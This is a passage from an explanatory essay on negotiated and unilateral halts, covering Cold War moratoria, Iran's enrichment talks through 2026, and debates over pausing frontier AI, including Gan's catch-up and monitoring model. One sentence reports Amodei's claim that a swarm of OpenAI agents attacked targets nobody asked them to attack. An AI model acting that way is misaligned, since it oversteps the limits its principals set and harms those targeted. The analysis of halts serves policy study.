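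The 1983 plan is probably the most practical form of an early halt. It covered activities that each side could observe, left the hard cases for later and depended on the other side halting too. It also shows why governments like to promise a halt in general terms, since the defenders of a particular factory or missile know what they stand to lose once the halt applies to it.

### Stopping alone

A government can avoid negotiating a halt by stopping on its own and inviting its rival to follow. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy of this kind, which he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. A government announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and asks for a response without making the concession depend on one. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. Throughout, the government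 keeps enough force to retaliate.

Scoville wanted something similar for strategic weapons. He suggested that the United States might give up more accurate MIRVs while the Soviet Union gave up additional very large missiles. These concessions are so different that negotiators would find it almost impossible to write the exchange into a treaty, but each government could judge for itself whether it was fair. A government might also be more willing to take a step it could reverse, and the experience would help negotiators draft a later treaty.

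A unilateral halt reassures a rival only if it requires a sacrifice large enough to deter a government that plans to exploit the rival, but small enough that a government that wants to cooperate will still make it. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, develops the general argument in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

A halt of the same length can meet that test for one side but not the other. In the earlier example, the leader adds 5 missiles a year and the follower adds 15. Suppose that a government that sincerely wants a treaty would give up as many as 12 missiles to get serious talks, while one that wants only good publicity would give up at most 4. If the follower stops alone for six months, it forgoes 7.5 missiles, so the leader can conclude that it is sincere. If the leader stops alone for six months, it forgoes only 2.5, which even a government seeking publicity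 would accept. To prove its sincerity, the leader would have to stop for more than nine and a half months, while the follower would need a little over three.

A leader whose rival ignores its moratorium may have offered too little. Western governments dismissed Brezhnev's halt to SS-20 missile deployments in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing lasted from August 1985 to February 1987, which made it a greater sacrifice, but the United States kept testing. Reagan's officials pointed out that the Soviet Union had stopped just after an intensive series of tests. Kydd gives more weight to Gorbachev's later concessions, including the unequal cuts in the 1987 missile treaty and his December 1988 announcement that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men.

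Scoville gave two cases in which a unilateral halt led to a treaty. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained, and within two months the superpowers signed a treaty banning such tests. In 1969 Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and an international convention banned these weapons in 1972.

Kennedy gave up little by halting atmospheric tests, since both sides had finished large test series the year before and could go on testing underground. He may have done more to persuade Khrushchev by sending a senior negotiator to Moscow and praising the Soviet people's sacrifices in the war. Nixon also gave up little when he renounced biological weapons, because the United States had nuclear weapons and saw limited military use for biological ones. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention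 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Scoville cited the convention as a success in 1977, when he could not have known that it had stopped only one of the superpowers.

### Iran, 2003–15

Negotiators with Iran have tried nearly every order of halt and talks. Iran is loosely the follower, because it has never had a nuclear weapon, and the halts applied mainly to it. Most concerned uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent.

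In October 2003, a year after the public learned of the enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment while they talked. The parties soon disagreed about what the suspension covered. Iran stopped feeding uranium into its centrifuges but continued making parts for new ones. In February 2004 it promised to stop that too, but it started again in the summer. In November the four governments signed a fuller agreement in Paris, which also covered the conversion of uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.

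Iran largely finished its conversion plant at Isfahan during the talks. Hassan Rouhani, its chief nuclear negotiator, told a council of officials in Tehran that the calm created by the talks had made this possible. When the suspension began, Iran was running only one group of 164 centrifuges at Natanz, so it gave up little enrichment in the first months and used the time to work on Isfahan. It gave up more by halting once it was ready to use both plants.

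Iran's own complaint was that a temporary suspension was turning into a permanent one, and it had some reason to think so. In early 2005 its negotiators suggested starting with a small number of centrifuges under inspection. The Europeans, knowing that Washington opposed any enrichment, did not take this up, and in August they asked Iran to make a lasting commitment not to enrich. Iran restarted conversion that month and enrichment early in 2006.

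In May 2006 the United States offered to join the European talks if Iran first suspended enrichment again, and in July the Security Council demanded that it do so. This was a strict precondition, though the six powers had offered reactors, trade and a pause in Security Council action in return. But Iran would have had to stop before it knew whether the final terms would let it enrich at all, and after 2005 it expected that they would not.

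Iran refused to suspend enrichment before talks, and by mid-2009 it had installed about 7,000 centrifuges. Critics of the precondition often cite this growth. The Obama administration then joined the talks without requiring a suspension first, and by late 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly half of them running. Most of the growth therefore came after Washington dropped the condition, and several rounds of talks without it also failed.

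The six powers and Iran reached an interim deal in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium to nearly 20 per cent, a level from which it could reach weapons grade quickly, and diluted or converted the material it had. It agreed not to install more centrifuges, start the idle ones or bring its unfinished reactor at Arak into operation. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants daily. Iran kept enriching to 5 per cent with the centrifuges it was already running.

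In return Iran received about $7 billion in relief over six months, mostly access to its own money, while the main oil and banking sanctions stayed in place. Both sides therefore had something to lose if the talks collapsed and much more to gain by finishing them. The parties extended the deal several times, and the negotiations took 20 months. During the extensions, American critics warned that Iran would be content with the interim relief, and Iranian critics said their country had given up its best leverage for too little.

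Under the final agreement of July 2015, Iran could run up to 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years it could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent and hold at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

In this case, the terms followed the balance of capability much as the follower's argument predicts. In 2005, with 164 centrifuges and a suspension in force, Iran could not get the Europeans to accept even a small enrichment plant. Ten years later, after building thousands of centrifuges, it won acceptance of a plant with more than 5,000. But sanctions did heavy economic damage in the meantime, cutting Iran's oil exports by more than half between 2011 and 2013.

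The comparison shows that talks can succeed without a full halt, and that a full halt can fail even when the follower accepts it. It cannot show that the order made the difference, because by 2013 sanctions were much tighter, Iranian voters had elected Rouhani president, and the United States had accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. That last concession may have mattered more than the timing, because it removed the danger that a pause would become permanent. Iran's case is also of little direct use for judging a mutual halt, since the United States never offered to stop building anything of its own.

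### The dispute over enrichment in 2025–26

The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. In talks that spring, Iran reportedly offered to return temporarily to enriching to 3.67 per cent in exchange for frozen funds and permission to export oil, but the Trump administration wanted enrichment to end. On 13 June, after a 60-day American deadline had passed, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States later bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Talks resumed in February 2026, but Israel and the United States attacked again later that month.

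The attacks made it harder to persuade Tehran to accept any halt during talks. At the Islamabad talks in April, the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, reportedly asked how Iran could trust Americans who had promised in Geneva not to attack during diplomacy. NDTV's *US Wanted 20-Year Freeze On Iran's Nuke Dreams*, which drew on American newspapers, reported that Washington was now asking for a 20-year suspension of enrichment and that Iran had offered up to five years. Both sides had moved, and the United States had earlier demanded a permanent end. The political scientist Ian Bremmer thought they might settle on twelve and a half years, the midpoint.

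The American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June that left the question open. JNS's *Full text* (2026) prints the version that an American official read to reporters. CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026) noted that day that Iran had not officially released the document. Until a final deal, Iran would maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no additional forces to the region. The two countries would discuss enrichment in the final negotiations, which were limited to 60 days unless both agreed to extend them.

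This made a halt the first thing agreed, with restrictions on both sides. But the text, as JNS reports it, did not define the status quo for a programme that had been bombed twice. Iran might have claimed that repairing a damaged centrifuge hall restored the status quo, while Washington might have claimed that the repair violated it.

The memorandum also reversed the usual precondition. Negotiations on the final deal would begin only after the parties had started to carry out certain promises, most of them American. The United States had to start lifting its naval blockade, allow Iranian oil exports and release frozen funds, while Iran had to arrange safe passage for ships through the Strait of Hormuz. Both sides had to stop fighting. The United States, as the leader, was now making concessions before the main talks, though it had imposed most of the restrictions it was lifting.

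The arrangement collapsed within weeks, mainly over control of the strait. Technical meetings took place, but the 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal, according to Global Times' *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Because the dispute was mainly about the strait, the collapse is poor evidence about nuclear standstills, but it does show that a halt to one activity depends on how the rivals behave elsewhere. Negotiators can easily forget this when they draft limits on centrifuges.

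Reports in November conflicted. *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, repeated a claim by Al Arabiya's unnamed sources that the two sides were close to agreeing on an enrichment cap of 3.67 per cent. Five days later, Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reported that the Iranian Foreign Ministry's spokesman had denied that Iran was about to suspend or reduce enrichment to reach a deal. The ministry's statement is a better guide to Iran's public position, though governments often deny concessions that they are still discussing.

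According to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, another unnamed source told Al Arabiya that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stock and not resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60 per cent material but not to send it abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports the same refusal from the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. The positions might be compatible on the stock, at least, since the June memorandum had named dilution inside Iran under international supervision as the minimum method.

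Enrichment itself was harder to settle. The Americans wanted a promise about the future, and Araghchi asked what use an agreement would be if the other side broke it two months later and the war resumed. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that a Qatari official said on 1 December that mediators were still passing messages between the two governments. The American blockade was back in place, and the two sides had not agreed on what either should do first.

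## Capabilities that spread by copying: the dispute over pausing frontier AI

In the missile examples, the follower adds 15 missiles a year whether or not the leader is building. But some followers make part of their progress by copying the leader. If the leader alone halts, they soon have less to copy, so both sides slow down.

The main example in 2026 was frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones, and would have been 13 to 14 months behind if they had not been able to follow the Americans so closely. One way to follow is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company can also adopt efficiency gains a rival has already proved, buy the same training material more cheaply, read published research or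 steal secrets.

Early that September, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies used the method.

### The argument over Amodei's essay

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that summer that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating the pace among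 companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, endorsed the idea of slowing down.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so he was not proposing a standstill. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also asked Washington to crack down on distillation. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), he expected such measures to slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

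Chinese researchers were suspicious of talk of slowing down. The day before the essay appeared, Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, but those still building their careers cannot. He thought a general pause could close the frontier before newcomers had a chance to compete. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, asked why the Americans always got to define the game and change its rules.

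Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Global Times that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would do so. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI, but did not say whom a pause would favour.

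Some American politicians thought a pause would favour China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its competitive edge to China if there were a moratorium. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was milder, saying that AI laboratories should answer for what they create but that the United States had to stay ahead. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and dismissed the calls to slow down.

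Johnson and Zhang could both be right, because they had different kinds of pause in mind. Johnson's warning makes sense if American companies stop and Chinese ones continue. Zhang was thinking of a pause that binds everyone. Global Times was attacking a third case, a slowdown combined with controls on China.

| Who stops | Controls on chips and copying | What happens to the gap during the halt |
|---|---|---|
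| American companies | None | It narrows, but more and more slowly |
| American companies | Tight | It narrows more slowly still |
| Both countries | None | It stays the same if copying stops too, and narrows if it doesn't |
| Both countries | Tight | It stays the same, but the leader's stock of chips may grow faster |

### If only the leader stops

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how long a leader could stop before a copying follower drew level. The formula in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, is

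*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀ ÷ *a*

*T*\* is the catch-up time in months, and *G*₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, *a*, and copying closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap. The ratio *u* is the gain from copying divided by the gain from research at the moment of the halt, and ln is the natural logarithm.

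Suppose the leader is 100 points ahead of the follower. Each month the follower gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.3 per cent of the gap by copying, which is 13.3 points at first. It therefore initially gains 16.7 points a month, and if the leader has been moving at the same speed, the leader is six months ahead.

If the leader now stops, the follower takes 12 months to close a six-month lead, because copying adds less as the gap narrows. After six months, the gap is still 31 points, and copying adds only about 4 points a month. The follower needs another six months to catch up. The formula gives the same answer with *u* at 3.9, since ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133 is about 12.

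A follower that gained all 16.7 points a month through its own research would catch up in six months. The more a follower depends on copying, the longer the leader can stand still before the follower catches up.

Gan assumed a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the copying rate to fit them. In a fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time, the follower copies 10.6 per cent of the gap each month, and 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured that share directly. If the true lead were eight months and the catch-up time still 12, the simple formula would give a share of 58 per cent.

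Johnson was right that an American halt would shrink the United States' lead from the first day, and on these figures a year-long halt would eliminate it. But a slowdown would not necessarily do so. In Gan's simple model, a follower never overtakes a leader thatAdvances at least as fast as the follower's own research, because copying cannot take a follower past what it copies. In the example, the leader could slow from 16.7 points a month to 3.4 and stay ahead. After a few years it would keep only a small fraction of its lead, which might not be enough to reassure Johnson.

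In the fuller model, the leader can stay ahead using less than 1 per cent of its computing power for research, compared with the half it uses at full speed. That figure depends on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's pace. If Chinese companies are better at original research than that, they would overtake a slow leader much sooner.

ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. If Washington limited laboratories' computing power, or their use of AI to automate research, the United States would probably lose a chunk of its lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its computers falls back less than one might expect. Chinese companies are also short of chips, which limits how fast they could catch up.

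American companies could instead keep building but wait longer before releasing their models. Suppose copying gives Chinese companies six months of progress, and the Americans hold each model back for an extra six months. The Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the best models in each country may hardly change. It could even widen, since the Americans would keep improving their unreleased models. This is closer to secrecy than to a halt, and it would do nothing about the dangers of the unreleased models inside the companies.

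### What the controls add

The controls on China affect both parts of the follower's progress. Restrictions on chips mainly reduce its own research, while measures against distillation and theft reduce copying. Gan tried each in the fuller model:

| Change to the follower | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Speed of its own research cut by a quarter | 13.5 months |
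| Rate of copying halved | 14.9 months |

Halving the rate of copying helps the leader more than halving the growth in the follower's research capacity, though Gan did not consider how hard or expensive either would be. A company can get around limits on copying by disguising the questions it sends to a rival's model. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Chinese companies could get around chip controls by renting advanced American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and Beijing could respond to tighter controls by restricting rare earth exports.

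None of these controls would let the United States stop completely and still widen its lead. In each row of the table, the follower eventually catches up. Amodei's forecast makes sense only if American companies keep improving their models. In the 100-point example, halving the copying rate cuts the follower's initial speed to 10 points a month. The leader could then slow from 16.7 points a month to 10 and keep its whole lead, or slow a little less and widen it.

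Global Times therefore had a point about combining a slowdown with controls. In a plan of this kind, the slowdown shrinks the leader's advantage and the controls restore it, so the controls are what would keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei made a slowdown conditional on Beijing not overtaking, and he said openly that he wanted the lead to grow because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. Someone who accepts this reason may think the controls are justified, but a Chinese government could not regard the plan as neutral.

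### If both sides stop

A mutual halt keeps the gap fixed only if the follower also stops copying. Gan assumes that each country gives up "capability-enhancing adoption" as well as its own research. If the two sides stopped only their research, the follower in the example would go on closing 13.3 per cent of the remaining gap each month. The gap would fall from 100 points to 45 after six months and 20 after a year. This would be the opposite of what Zhang feared, since the follower would catch up by copying existing work while the leader stood still.

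Negotiators could stop some kinds of copying more easily than others. Distilling a large model takes a large training run, which a ban on such runs would cover. Engineers could still read papers, test ideas on small models, and use what they had learned once the halt ended, so the halt would only postpone some of the copying.

If copying does stop, Zhang's complaint depends on whether Chinese companies would otherwise have gained ground. Some evidence suggests they would have. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in July that its Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Global Times cited Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which put the best American models only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese ones. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's figure of six or seven months, since a small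 difference in test scores can take a long time to close.

Chinese companies were also spending heavily to catch up. Exame reports that the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Z.ai announced it had raised about $5 billion and planned to put 60 per cent of it into its next model and a system that could train itself.

On the other hand, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI was helping to build AI. If so, the gap in capability could widen even if the follower stayed the same number of months behind. Suppose both countries double the speed of their research and the copying rate stays the same. The follower remains six months behind, but those six months now cover 200 points instead of 100. A halt before the acceleration would hold the gap at 100 points, which would be better for China than 200. A Chinese official who expected the gap to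 widen this way would have reason to propose a halt.

The objection is stronger if American chip controls continue during a mutual halt. Both countries would stop improving their models, but the United States would add to its stock of advanced chips faster than China could, so it would be better placed when the halt ended. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. A halt with the controls in place would therefore extend the most important American advantage.

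Anthropic argues, in its two scenarios for 2028, that successful safety talks with China are most likely if America has kept its lead in computing power. Bargaining theory partly supports this, because China should accept worse terms if it expects to do badly without a deal. But China also has less to gain from a halt that leaves its worst problem, a shortage of computing power, unsolved, and it can use the time to make its own chips. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, accepts that the arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks that putting them at the front of a proposed partnership leaves little political room to negotiate one.

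### Chips that pile up during the halt

Even if both sides comply with a halt, they keep building up resources they could use to restart. If the two taxi firms stopped buying cabs but kept saving money, the gap would stay at 20 cabs, while the number each firm could buy if it broke the agreement would grow every month. AI companies would build up computing power in the same way, because they would keep installing chips during a halt, if only to serve customers, and could switch them to research.

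Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a company needs four times as much of it to do research twice as fast. After two years, each country has 16 times as much computing power and could do research four times as fast as at the start, though neither has improved its models.

This shortens the leader's response window, the time it has to respond if the follower secretly starts again. The window is 12 months when the halt begins, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It falls by about half rather than three-quarters because, in the model, extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not its copying.

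An inspection standard that works at the start of a halt can therefore fail later. If inspectors take ten months to discover a secret programme, they would catch one started in the first weeks of the halt two months before the follower overtook the leader. If the programme started a year later, the follower would overtake the leader more than a month before inspectors discovered it.

The same chips help the leader if both sides restart openly. In the 100-point example, after a two-year halt, the leader would advance about 67 points a month and the follower about 27, because the follower's research would be four times as fast but its copying would not. A long halt therefore makes a breakout by the follower more dangerous, but it also makes an agreed restart more favourable to the leader. The leader's gain is less certain, because a follower with 16 times as many chips could probably distil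 models faster too.

Gan also assumes that both countries' research capacity grows at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of following the Americans closely while working to catch up in chip production, where China is very far behind. If the strategy succeeded during a halt, the response window would shrink faster than in Gan's example. Chip controls would keep the window open longer, which gives the leading country a reason to insist on them. Beijing objected to these controls more than to any other part of Amodei's plan.

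### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Gan treats the halt as a game in which each country can comply or secretly advance. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both advance. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Without monitoring, both would advance, because each does better by advancing whatever the other does, even though both would do better if both complied.

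Most of the gain from cooperating, 0.9 of the 1.5, comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, and the rest is money saved on development. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe or loss of control is 80 per cent if both countries race. If both halt for a year and spend it on safety research, the chance falls to 27 per cent, and if only the leader does so, it falls to 29 per cent. A joint halt, however, can last longer than a year without the follower overtaking the leader.

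Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating unattractive and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race:

*ξ* ÷ *w* ≤ *m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) ÷ *η*

Here *m* is the intensity of monitoring, measured as the monthly rate at which it would discover a secret programme, and *w* is the response window. *C* is the value of cooperating, *R* the value of racing, and *T* the value of a successful breakout. Each country pays *η* per unit of monitoring, and Gan sets *η* at 27. The temptation to cheat, *ξ*, equals ln[(*T* − *R*) ÷ (*C* − *R*)], or 0.383.

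On the first day, deterrence needs a discovery rate of 0.383 ÷ 12, or about 0.032 a month. Neither country will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, so there is room for an agreement. As the window shrinks, the rate that deterrence needs goes up while the most they will pay stays the same:

| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Discovery rate needed | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
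|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1 to each country, so by month 24 both would rather race than pay for the inspections. The two limits are equal when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the halt. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times that long.

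Gan's deterrence is also weaker than the word suggests. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors discover a secret programme in time in only 32 per cent of cases. This is enough to make cheating no better than complying on average, but about two in three attempts to cheat would still succeed. If the leader insisted that a breakout have at most a one-in-ten chance of success, monitoring would have to be six times as intense on the first day, and neither country would pay for that at Gan's price.

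### How far to trust the 18.9 months

Gan describes the numbers behind the 18.9-month date as illustrative. He did not base the values that the two governments place on survival and on control of AI on evidence, and he also invented the figure for the cost of monitoring. The working paper has not been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and reports checking all of its output himself.

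The argument about the shrinking response window rests mostly on the assumption that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out a full three-year halt does overtake the frozen American models. But once it is ahead it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The window therefore sets a deadline only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the country that holds it can use it to cripple the other's computers.

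Among the numerical inputs, the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring most affect how long the agreement lasts. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last 10.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last 31.8 months, nearly to the end of the three-year halt in the example. If monitoring cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. The agreement would also last 10.9 months if a country needed two months to restart after discovering a breach.

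The two countries may also be more alike than they are in Gan's main example. If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of a halt. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement with such a rival could never begin. Chinese companies that depend less on copying would therefore be harder to include in a halt, even if the visible gap is the same.

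The values Gan uses in the game are milder than the risks in the scenario it is based on, and using the scenario's risks changes the result. Racing is then so dangerous that, for the first six months, the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than resume racing. The leader's threat to resume is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

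Negotiators could lengthen the halt by agreeing that both countries will do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both, which extends the agreement to 25.5 months in the main example. The model includes only the financial cost of inspections. A government that feared what inspectors might learn, as several did in the arms control cases, would accept less monitoring than Gan calculates.

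The argument's more durable point is that the balance can change during a halt even if the capability gap stays fixed. As long as chips accumulate and help a cheater catch up, the time available to respond to cheating shrinks, regardless of how one values the outcomes. A treaty could address this by requiring faster detection each year, limiting new chips or setting an earlier restart.

### What the two governments agreed

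American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in 2024. In September 2026 they planned further talks on the risks of frontier models, ahead of a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping on 24 September. In a footnote to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

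A hotline could help with a later halt, even though it does not limit what a company or government may build. A country that sees a rival's systems behaving strangely needs a way to find out whether it is watching an accident or a breakout.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He wanted Washington to try to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".
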